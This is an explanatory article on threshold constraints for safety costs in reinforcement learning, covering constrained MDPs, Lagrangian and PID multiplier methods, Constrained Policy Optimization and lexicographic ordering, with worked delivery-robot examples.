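# Satisficing thresholds on secondary objectives: how they are set and how they fail

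## What is a threshold on a secondary objective?

A threshold on a secondary objective is a level that some measure of harm, risk or disturbance has to meet while an AI agent maximises a primary objective, usually success at its task. The secondary objective, often safety, only has to be good enough, and someone has to define good enough as a number. This approach comes mainly from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal as it can.

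### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office. Its control program is the agent, and the corridors, desks, people and vases make up its environment. At each moment the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, such as a turn of the wheels. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a policy as a function from states to probabilities over actions, so the choice of action can be partly random. The designer assigns a number, called the reward, to what happens, such as one point for each parcel that arrives. The return is the total reward over an episode, which here is one working shift, and it is usually averaged over many shifts. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

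That reward does not account for vases, so if the shortest route to the mailroom clips a plinth, a policy that maximises deliveries will keep clipping it, and the broken vase is a side effect. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider only side effects caused by the reward itself, which would occur even under an optimal policy for that reward. Damage from a robot that has not yet learned to steer is a separate problem, safe exploration. The paper divides what the designer wants into a part about the task and a part about the environment. The second part is much easier to get wrong because it has to cover everything that should stay as it was.

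To keep track of harm the designer can add a second number, the cost, where lower is better. Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, works this way. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), who introduced it, set the cost by default to 1 at any time step when the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile block that stands for a vase, and to 0 otherwise. The simulator reports this cost separately from the reward. For a policy π, with r and c for the reward and cost at each step, the two totals are

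R(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]  and  C(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T],

where E means the average over many episodes and T is the last step. Many papers also count later steps for less, which changes little here. The threshold, also called the cost limit, is a number d such that C(π) ≤ d is acceptable. For the office robot, d might be two knocked objects per shift.

### Satisficing, on everything or on some things

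Satisficing means taking an option that clears a set level instead of looking for the best one. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) traces the word, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", to a 1956 paper by the economist Herbert Simon. Simon claimed that animals and people get by this way, and that their behaviour falls well short of the maximising that economic theory assumed.

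Simon had published the formal model a year earlier, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He imagined someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Each offer is then either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the seller can accept the first satisfactory one. When an option has several aspects, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, Simon's rule sets a minimum for each and counts the option as satisfactory only if it reaches all of them. The rule needs no rate of exchange between salary and climate. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of more than sixty years of work on the idea, also emphasizes that separate minimums allow a choice between things that share no common scale.

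Under the basic rule of Simon's 1955 model, an agent satisfices on every objective and maximises none. An agent with a threshold on a secondary objective satisfices only on that objective, such as cost, and maximises its main one, such as return. Simon knew this arrangement from linear programming, the mathematics of planning under limits. A feasible programme stays within the limits, as when a mobilisation plan needs no more workers or steel than the economy has, and the optimal programme is the feasible one with the highest payoff. Simon proposed replacing the search for the highest payoff with a minimum payoff to reach. The agent with a cost threshold still looks for the highest payoff, so only its treatment of cost is satisficing in the 1955 sense. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which applies thresholds to language models, uses the term more loosely, citing Simon's 1956 paper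 for the view that people optimise their key goals and keep the others at acceptable levels.

Suppose the robot's designer would be content with eight deliveries and no more than two knocked objects per shift. A program that satisfices on both can stop at the first policy it finds that meets these thresholds. One that maximises deliveries under the same limit on knocked objects will keep searching, and will use up the remaining allowance wherever another knock makes another delivery possible.

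Simon's levels also change, rising when satisfactory options turn out to be easy to find and falling when they are hard to find, whereas a cost limit ordinarily stays where the designer set it. Simon wanted to model how a mind with little information and limited powers of calculation makes choices, while the designer of the robot wants to stop task reward from offsetting damage.

### An exchange rate, a level, or a level and a ranking

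There are three common ways to bring the cost into the agent's problem, and a small invented case is enough to tell them apart. Let the robot have four driving styles, with these averages per shift:

| Driving style | Deliveries (R) | Objects knocked (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Creeping | 6 | 0 |
| Steady | 9 | 1 |
| Brisk | 11 | 3 |
| Fast | 12 | 8 |

A fixed penalty subtracts the cost from the reward at a constant weight w, and the agent maximises the difference:

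maximise R(π) − w · C(π).

Here the designer chooses a weight w, the number of deliveries that one knocked object is worth. At w = 0.1 the fast style wins with 11.2 points, at w = 0.5 the brisk style wins with 9.5, and at w = 2 the steady style wins with 7. Once w passes 3, the robot creeps. The problem sets no limit on damage; the amount depends on the weight. The table makes it easy to find a weight that gives tolerable damage, but a designer about to train a robot has no such table. Ray and colleagues' main complaint about penalties is that they know of no way to convert a desired safety specification into the correct weight and check it before training. Too small a weight yields unsafe behaviour, and too large a weight may prevent the agent from learning anything.

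The second formulation states the limit outright:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent maximises return subject to limits on one or more expected costs. The designer sets a limit for each cost instead of an exchange rate between cost and return. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a fixed penalty, the designer sets the fine before training. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it, so the algorithm finds the exchange rate between earnings and collisions.

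With d = 2, the brisk and fast styles exceed the limit, so steady driving is the best single style allowed. But a policy may mix styles. A robot that drives steadily on half its shifts and briskly on the other half knocks over two objects and makes ten deliveries on average. It makes more deliveries than steady driving and still meets the limit, because the limit applies to the average.

Wachi and colleagues count seven common ways of writing a safety constraint and describe the limit on expected total cost as one of the most popular. They say it is popular because cost then has the same mathematical form as return, so existing methods carry over. Other versions on their list are stricter. One caps the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode, another requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, and some apply a limit at every time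 step. "No more than two knocks" can therefore mean different things, and the mixed policy above would fail the version that has to hold on every shift.

A threshold can also be impossible to meet. Reverdy and colleagues note that in satisficing generally, no option will satisfy a level set above the best that any option offers. Researchers call a policy feasible if it meets every threshold, and a problem feasible if it has at least one such policy.

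The third approach is a strict priority. The agent compares actions on safety first, but only up to the threshold, and looks at the task only to break ties. Writing C(a) and R(a) for the cost and return to expect after action a, the agent prefers a to b if

max(C(a), d) < max(C(b), d), or if these are equal and R(a) > R(b).

Taking the larger of C and d treats all costs at or below the threshold as equal. This rule is called thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) because it works like the ordering of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. The designer sets the threshold and ranks the objectives. If the choice of driving style is a single action and d = 2, creeping and steady driving tie on safety, so steady driving ranks higher because it makes more deliveries.

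The priority rule agrees with the limit so far, at least among the four unmixed styles. Now suppose that building work closes the wide corridor and leaves only the brisk and fast styles. The constrained problem then has no solution, because neither style stays within two knocks. The priority rule still picks brisk driving, because 3 is less than 8, and it would do so even if fast driving made a hundred deliveries. A fixed penalty of 0.1 per object still picks fast driving.

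### Why safety seemed to suit a threshold

Ray and colleagues chose the constrained form partly because, they argue, safety requirements generally have a natural saturation point. At that point the system satisfies the requirement, and a lower cost "no longer makes the system meaningfully or usefully safer". The threshold marks that point. In their view, multi-objective reinforcement learning, the wider study of agents with several objectives, has no standard equivalent.

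Simon had already defended a two-valued payoff on similar grounds. A seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory would still prefer $25,000. One of Simon's answers to this objection was that a step from unsatisfactory to satisfactory can be a fair approximation to the true curve if each further dollar is worth much less than the last. The saturation argument has the same form, with safety in place of money. The step is a good approximation if the benefit of reducing the safety cost flattens out near the threshold, but a poor one if each unit of cost does as much damage as the one before.

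Whether it is useful to reduce a cost below its threshold depends on what the cost measures. Noise below a certain level disturbs nobody, so making a robot quieter than that gains little. But a robot that breaks one vase per shift does half the damage of a robot that breaks two, whatever the limit. Ray and colleagues offer saturation as a remark, without an experiment to support it, and their scoring does not quite follow it. They judge a training run partly by its average cost over all of training, including cost below the threshold, arguing that equal sums of cost typically carry equal amounts of risk. If two agents both meet the limit and earn the same return, the one with the lower average cost ranks higher.

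Besides saturation, they cite engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. They also conjecture that it helps to keep "do"s and "don't"s apart, because a cost for striking a person applies to any job, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. They report the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it can make the agent unsafe, so constraints may only move the difficulty elsewhere. They reply that a program can learn costs from human judgements just as it can learn rewards. In any case, the objection applies to all three formulations, since each starts from a cost that somebody has defined.

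### How much impact to allow

Research on side effects came to the same choice from another direction. Its aim was to spare the designer from listing every vase, by penalising change to the environment in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, break such a penalty into a baseline, which is a state to compare with, and a measure of deviation from it. The baseline may be the state that would have come about had the robot done nothing. Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, records how far the agent's actions have reduced the range of states that it can still reach. A smashed vase rules out every future that contains the vase, whereas the robot can push a displaced chair back. Lindner and colleagues write the whole scheme as a fixed penalty:

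reward = specified reward − λ × deviation from the baseline,

where λ plays the part of w.

A designer cannot require zero impact, because a delivery is itself a change and almost any movement has further effects. Lindner and colleagues consider environments where small disturbances grow large, as they do in the weather. Unless λ is small, an agent in such an environment does nothing. If λ is small enough for the agent to move, the agent can do real damage, because the measure does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They observe that it usually does not matter if a robot alters the weather by driving around, but it would matter if the robot caused a hurricane.

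The designer therefore has to decide how much impact to tolerate, either by setting a penalty for each unit of impact or by setting a limit. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021) treats this as a problem with several objectives and describes the goal as avoiding "unacceptable side-effects", which implies that some side effects are acceptable.

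## How does an agent maximise reward under a limit on expected cost?

Finding the best policy under a cost limit is a solved problem for small environments with known dynamics. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference, and it covers a linear programme, a Lagrangian approach and the number of randomisations. In large environments, where a neural network has to learn the policy by trial and error, training algorithms approximate the same theory and have weaker guarantees.

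### Altman's formulation

In a CMDP the reward r(s, a) and the cost c(s, a) at each step depend on the current state s and the action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends on nothing earlier than s and a. A distribution μ gives the chance of starting in each state. In the most common version a step at time t counts for γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The problem is then

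maximise R(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The smallest interesting case has one decision. Suppose a vehicle can take either of two routes, and the designer wants a collision probability of at most 0.10 per trip:

| Route | Return | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.20 |
| Slow | 6 | 0.02 |

With a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the collision probability. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit, while always taking the slow route meets it but leaves four-fifths of the allowance unused. If the agent takes the fast route with probability p, its expected cost is 0.02 + 0.18p and its return is 6 + 4p. It should therefore raise p until the cost reaches 0.10, at p = 0.08/0.18, or about 44%, where the return is 7.78. No policy that meets the limit has a higher return, although the agent still runs a 20%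 risk of collision on each fast trip.

### The linear programme over visits

With many states the same calculation needs a change of variables. Return is not a simple function of the policy, because a different choice in one corridor changes how often the robot reaches the next, and the effects of the two choices multiply. The solution is to work with how often the agent visits each pair of state and action. The occupancy measure of a policy is

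x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares: (1 − γ)R(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), and likewise for cost. As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, explain, this turns the CMDP into a linear programme. With the scaling above, it reads

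maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d,

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The equations in the third line require the time spent in each state to equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Any x that satisfies them corresponds to a real policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σₐ x(s, a). For the two routes, the solution is x(fast) = 0.44 and x(slow) = 0.56.

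The recovered policy depends only on the current state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that restates much of Altman's theory, proves that policies with memory can do no better. Applying the same division to the occupancy measure of any policy, with or without memory, gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure, and so the same return and cost.

Standard solvers handle the programme efficiently at moderate sizes. But it requires the transition probabilities and a variable for every pair of state and action, which makes it impractical for a robot whose states are camera images. It is still useful in theory, and *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) derives its results from it.

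### Why the best policy may have to randomise

A decision problem without cost limits always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state. With cost limits, the optimal policy may have to randomise, but only in a few states. The linear programme has one balance equation per state and one inequality per limit, and a basic theorem guarantees an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than constraints. Each state the agent visits needs at least one nonzero variable, so with M limits, at most M are left for second actions. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proved this bound more generally, for countably many states. A robot with thousands of states and one cost limit therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

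The agent can also randomise once, by drawing a policy at the start and following it throughout. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove that with J limits on nonnegative total costs, a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies is enough, under mild conditions. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) lowers this number for long-run averages by counting only the binding limits, which are those the optimal solution meets exactly. If only one of a hundred limits is binding, a mixture of two policies is enough.

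The right action in a state can therefore depend on what happens in other states. The blog post gives an example with two states. In the left state, moving earns a point of reward but loses a point on the constrained measure, while staying earns nothing on either. In the right state, the only available action earns a point on both. The average on the constrained measure must not fall below zero, and only the first step counts. If half of all episodes begin on the left, the agent can always move there, because the points gained on the constrained measure in the right state offset those lost in the left. If three-quarters begin on the left, it can move there at most a third of the time, and if all episodes begin there, it can never move.

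In this example, no single policy is best for every starting distribution, whereas an unconstrained problem always has such a policy. According to Bellman's principle of optimality, which underlies most methods for unconstrained problems, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates this principle. Limits that apply along each individual run avoid the problem.

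A designer may prefer a deterministic policy, which never chooses actions at random. The blog post gives accountability and explainability as reasons, for example in autonomous driving. But deterministic policies can earn less reward (6 instead of 7.78 in the route example), and they are harder to find. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all large instances. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start. Two limits together force the agent to return to its start after exactly as many steps as there are points. The same question is easy for randomised policies under a single limit, because one can find the policy with the lowest cost and check whether that cost is within the limit.

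### The multiplier as a price

The alternative to solving the linear programme is to attach a price to cost. For a price λ ≥ 0, called the Lagrange multiplier, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) + λ(d − C(π)).

For a fixed λ ≥ 0, the term λd does not depend on the policy, so maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. Write g(λ) for the maximum. A policy that meets the limit has d − C(π) ≥ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least its return. Therefore g(λ) is an upper bound on R\*, the best return available within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound.

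For the two routes, always driving fast gives L = 10 − 0.10λ and always driving slowly gives L = 6 + 0.08λ. Mixtures give values in between, so g(λ) is the larger of the two. As λ rises, the first falls and the second rises, so g is lowest where they cross, at λ\* = 4/0.18, or about 22.2. Its value there is 7.78, which matches the best return found earlier.

The multiplier λ measures the return gained per unit of extra allowed cost. If the designer relaxes the limit from 0.10 to 0.11, the best return rises from 7.78 to 8.00, a gain of about 22.2 times the 0.01 increase in the limit. Over a hundred trips, each additional collision the designer permits raises the total return by about 22 points. Kushwaha and colleagues likewise interpret λ as a price, and a high value at the optimum means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce cost. The value depends on the units. *Responsive Safety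 in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies the correct λ by the same constant and leaves the best policy unchanged.

Suppose that the lowest bound equals the best return, as it does here. Then, for an optimal policy π\*,

R\* = g(λ\*) ≥ L(π\*, λ\*) = R\* + λ\*(d − C(π\*)) ≥ R\*.

The first and last terms in the chain of inequalities are equal, so all its terms are equal, and λ\*(d − C(π\*)) = 0. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that either λ\* is zero or the policy's expected cost equals the limit d. When the limit is 0.25, the agent always drives fast and its expected cost is 0.05 below the limit, so λ\* is zero and loosening the limit would not increase its reward. When the limit is 0.10, λ\* is positive, so the optimal policy's expected cost is exactly 0.10.

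The blog post explains why the agent can't simply be trained on r − λ\*c without the limit, even when λ\* is known. With λ\* = 22.2, the fast route is worth 10 − 4.44 and the slow one 6 − 0.44, which is 5.56 in both cases. Every mixture of the two routes therefore scores equally well on r − λ\*c, including always driving fast, which causes twice the permitted collisions. Complementary slackness is needed to select the mixture that takes the fast route 44% of the time.

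### When the two problems have the same value

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the lowest bound equals the best return for both finite and continuous sets of states and actions. The theorem requires that rewards and costs be bounded and that some policy satisfy every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result was unsurprising for finite problems, since linear programmes have this property. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998), had already shown that the primal and dual programmes have the same optimal value under appropriate conditions in a more general setting.

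The proof depends on how the best return changes with the limit. For the two routes, the best return rises in a straight line from 6 at a limit of 0.02 to 10 at a limit of 0.20, then stays flat. This curve is concave, which together with Slater's condition is enough to make the duality gap zero. It is concave because the agent can mix policies. If one policy suits a strict limit and another a loose one, some policy has the average of their occupancy measures, and so the average of their returns and costs. Without mixtures, the best return would stay at 6 until the limit reached 0.20, then jump to 10. The dual would still give 7.78 at a limit of 0.10, leaving a gap of 1.78.

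Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap even though return is not a concave function of the policy, concavity being the usual condition for a zero gap. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites their theorem to rule out non-concavity as the reason constrained problems are difficult.

Slater's condition holds in the route example because the slow route's expected cost of 0.02 is below the limit of 0.10. If the limit were exactly 0.02, the condition would fail. The duality gap would still be zero in this example, but any λ of 22.2 or more would solve the dual, so the multiplier would no longer give a single exchange rate between reward and cost. If the limit were below 0.02, no policy would be feasible, g(λ) would decrease without bound as λ grew, and an algorithm searching for the right λ would keep raising it indefinitely.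 *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a method that detects this situation and returns a policy that violates the limits as little as possible.

Neural networks add another gap. Suppose that for any policy a network can reproduce its action probabilities to within ε in every state. Paternain and colleagues show that the optimal dual value then falls short of R\* by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ), where the constant grows with the multipliers. They tested this in a grid world with a short, unsafe bridge and a longer, safe route over a second bridge. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap widened when they made the policy coarser by grouping neighbouring squares, and the agent could not learn the task with the coarsest version. They also acknowledge that most networks in use do not meet their assumption, because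 they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a policy cannot represent a 44/56 choice between two very different manoeuvres.

### Alternating updates of policy and multiplier

The dual suggests a training procedure. Start with some λ, often zero, and repeat two steps:

1. Improve the policy on the penalised reward r − λc.
2. Measure the policy's cost and set λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

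The second step raises the multiplier on cost when cost is over the limit and lowers it when cost is under. Paternain and colleagues analyse the case where the first step finds a nearly optimal policy for the current multiplier. They prove that the dual value comes close to R\* after a number of updates proportional to 1/η and to the inverse of the desired accuracy. How close depends on η, on the network's ε and on the error of the learning algorithm in the first step. In the two-bridge world, the gap vanished when they solved the first step exactly, and shrank more slowly when they replaced that step with a single small improvement of the policy.

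This theorem is about a value, and the policy at any particular update can be unacceptable even when the value is good. Suppose the procedure runs on the two routes with η = 100 and solves the first step exactly. When λ is below 22.2, the best response is always to drive fast, which adds 10 to λ. When λ is above 22.2, the best response is always to drive slowly, which subtracts 8. Starting from zero, λ goes to 10, 20 and 30, and then repeats a cycle of nine updates: 22, 32, 24, 16, 26, 18, 28, 20, 30. In each cycle the agent drives fast four times and slowly five times, so it drives fast the correct 44% of the time, and its average collision probability is exactly 0.10. But no single policy in the sequence is the right one, and the four fast ones have a collision probability of 0.20. Smaller steps narrow the swings in λ, but the policy still jumps between always driving fast and always driving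 slowly.

Storing the policies and drawing one at random for each trip can recover the right behaviour. If only the last policy is used, as is common with neural networks, its cost depends on when training stopped. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* avoids this by regularising the updates so that the last policy itself converges.

In practice, few algorithms solve the first step fully. They take a small step on the policy, then a small step on the multiplier, and sources disagree about which should move faster. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on moving the multiplier more slowly, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. The blog post argues that this usual order is wrong. In a simulation with one state, two actions and no noise, only the slower of the two variables settled. When the multiplier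 was slower, the policy kept swinging between its two deterministic extremes. This is a toy case, and its author reports having seen no complete analysis of the opposite order, but the result matches the arithmetic of the two routes. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) adds that methods with two speeds place strict requirements on learning rates, which are hard to tune.

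At best, the Lagrangian method is guaranteed to converge to a good solution by the end of training, under assumptions that neural networks meet only roughly. It gives no guarantee about cost during training.

### Why the multiplier oscillates, and the PID correction

With small steps on both sides the oscillation has a simple mechanical form. Let p be the probability of driving fast and treat time as continuous. The penalised return changes by 4 − 0.18λ for each unit of p, so gradient updates give

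p′ = 4 − 0.18λ and λ′ = α(0.18p − 0.08),

where a prime means the rate of change and α is the multiplier's learning rate. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

p″ = −0.0324α(p − 0.44).

As long as p stays between 0 and 1, this is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so the policy oscillates around 44% forever. The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it keeps rising until cost falls back to the limit. By then the penalty is too high, and cost falls well below the limit before the multiplier has dropped enough to stop it.

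Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier update as an integral controller, which responds only to accumulated error. In training, they observed a quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which damping comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The example with two routes has no curvature, so nothing damps the oscillation.

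Their remedy is the PID rule, for proportional, integral and derivative, a standard design for thermostats and other controllers. After each measurement of cost C, with C₋ for the previous one, the rule computes

λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, C − C₋)),

where I is the running sum of violations, never allowed to fall below zero, and the three K's are constants that the designer tunes. With K_P = K_D = 0 it reduces to the ordinary update. The proportional term responds to the present violation at once. In the spring equation it adds −0.0324βp′, with β for its strength, and this acts as friction. The derivative term raises the penalty while cost is still climbing, even if it has not yet reached the limit. It ignores falling cost, so it does not hold back improvement.

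Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, on robots from a simple point to a four-legged machine with twelve joints. Under the ordinary update, cost oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly, in most environments. In a task where the four-legged robot has to press buttons, proportional control damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and return stayed good. To compare settings, they added up all violations over training. The proportional term lowered this total over a wide range of K_I in all four environments compared. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in the button task and slowed the approach to the limit.

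A faster multiplier, with a high K_I and no proportional term, also suppresses oscillation, but the penalty jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, and long-run return fell. The proportional term gave a quick response with a steadier penalty, so the robot could keep learning its task at every update.

OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a benchmark comparison from a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, supports the same conclusion. Over four tasks, with ten million steps and five random seeds each, the ordinary Lagrangian method showed large swings and large maximum violations, and the PID version markedly reduced the extremes. The plots omit data more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they may understate the worst violations.

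The evidence for PID control is mainly experimental. Stooke and colleagues derive the damping effect for a simplified continuous system and leave a more rigorous analysis to later work. They do not prove an upper limit on cost during training. At the end of training, the integral term is meant to remove any remaining violation, as in the ordinary method.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

A multiplier method corrects a violation after it has happened. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out to keep every policy during training near or within the limit. Their algorithm, CPO, solves a small constrained problem at each update. Let πₖ be the current policy. Its advantage A(s, a) is the extra return from taking action a in state s instead of acting as πₖ usually does there, and A_C(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. CPO chooses the new policy π to

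maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

The averages are over states from the current policy's experience and actions from the new policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over states. The last line defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one that its data are still a fair guide. To enforce the limit, the algorithm computes a new multiplier at each update instead of adjusting the old one.

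On the two routes, suppose the agent starts by driving fast on 10% of trips and δ = 0.01. The first update can raise this to about 14.5%. The sixth reaches 44% and stops there, because the cost constraint now binds. There is no overshoot, since with a single decision the forecast of cost is exact. In longer tasks the forecast has an error. The new policy will visit different states from those in which the agent collected its data. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting excess:

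C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. With γ = 0 the excess disappears, as in the route example. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 it is 1,400 times ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. It shows that small steps limit the damage, but in long tasks it is a loose ceiling.

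Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that would never break the limit or reduce return, provided that training starts from a feasible policy. It subtracts a penalty for every change to the policy. When γ is near 1, the penalty is so large that training progresses very slowly, so they chose the trust region to allow larger steps.

The working algorithm approximates further. It uses linear estimates of return and cost and a quadratic estimate of the divergence, solves that simpler problem, and shortens the step if sampled data show that it would break the constraint. If a bad update has taken the policy so far over the limit that no allowed step can bring it back, CPO temporarily ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by constraining a higher cost that includes a learned prediction of whether the robot is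 about to enter an unsafe state. Zhang and colleagues list remaining errors from sampling, the simplified formulas and an approximate matrix inversion. They report that infeasible updates are common and that recovery does not always work well.

In the original experiments, a simulated robot's task was either to run in a circle wider than the permitted zone or to gather apples among bombs. CPO kept the constrained cost close to its limit in every task, and almost exactly at the limit in the simplest ones. The comparison method, with alternating updates, usually ended within the limit but sometimes exceeded it during training. In one task, its cost stayed within the limit until about iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough to compensate. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robots within the limit but could substantially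 reduce their return.

Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues, who include Achiam, acknowledge that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym tests. In OmniSafe's comparison, both CPO and the ordinary Lagrangian method earned high rewards with large fluctuations in cost, although CPO's fluctuations were smaller. Unlike the Lagrangian and PID methods, CPO has a theoretical ceiling on cost at each update, but it holds only for exact solutions with exact averages. The theory also limits how much return a single update can lose, but neither limit implies that training will end at the best feasible policy.

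Several successors to CPO keep its local problem but solve it differently. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first takes a step that improves reward, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint. In OmniSafe's tests it was more cautious than CPO, with lower costs and lower rewards. Zhang and colleagues' method first finds the ideal update, ignoring what the network can represent. This update multiplies each action's current probability by an exponential factor that grows with the action's return advantage and shrinks with its cost advantage. The ideal update obeys CPO's bound, but the network only approximates that update. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from CPO's 2017 problem, including its cost forecast and trust region.

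## What happens when the threshold ranks safety strictly above the task?

In 1998, Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári built a learning algorithm on thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO). TLO works as its designer would expect for a single decision but often fails over a sequence of decisions, and researchers have only partly fixed this problem.

### Capping the safety value

The 1998 algorithm adapts Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. With two objectives the agent keeps two estimates, Q_S for safety and Q_R for the task. Higher is better for both, so the safety value is minus the expected cost, and the threshold τ is minus the cost limit d. As Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement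 Learning*, describe the rule, the agent caps each safety value at the threshold and then compares:

A₁(s) = the actions with the highest min(Q_S(s, a), τ)

chosen action = the member of A₁(s) with the highest Q_R(s, a).

Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction. The safety value of each action is minus the expected number of objects the robot will knock over in the rest of the shift, and the task value is the expected number of deliveries it will make.

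| Action | Task value | Safety value | Capped at 0 | Capped at −1 | Capped at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Long corridor | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Short corridor | 6 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Through the workshop | 7 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| **Choice** | | | **Wait** | **Long corridor** | **Short corridor** |

At a threshold of −1, waiting and the long corridor tie on safety, so the robot takes the long corridor because it scores higher on deliveries. At −1.5, the short corridor also ties on safety, and the robot switches to it because it scores highest on deliveries. The switch is abrupt, so a small error in a safety value near the threshold can change what the robot does.

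With more than two objectives, the designer ranks them and sets a threshold for each except the last. Most CMDP methods don't rank their limits, but Tercan and Prabhu point out that a series of CMDPs can reproduce the ranking. The designer first checks whether any policy meets the most important limit, then whether any meets the first two together, and so on until the problem becomes infeasible. In practice it is hard to tell an infeasible problem from one that takes a long time to learn.

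### Low-impact agents that stop moving

Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and colleagues applied the ordering to side effects in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. Their agent uses a potential-based safety reward derived from the state of the environment. A potential-based reward assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and gives the agent the change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), at each step. If Φ is minus the number of objects out of place, the agent gets −1 for pushing a chair aside and +1 for putting it back. Without discounting, the rewards for an episode add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), so the agent is penalized only for the disturbance that remains at the end.

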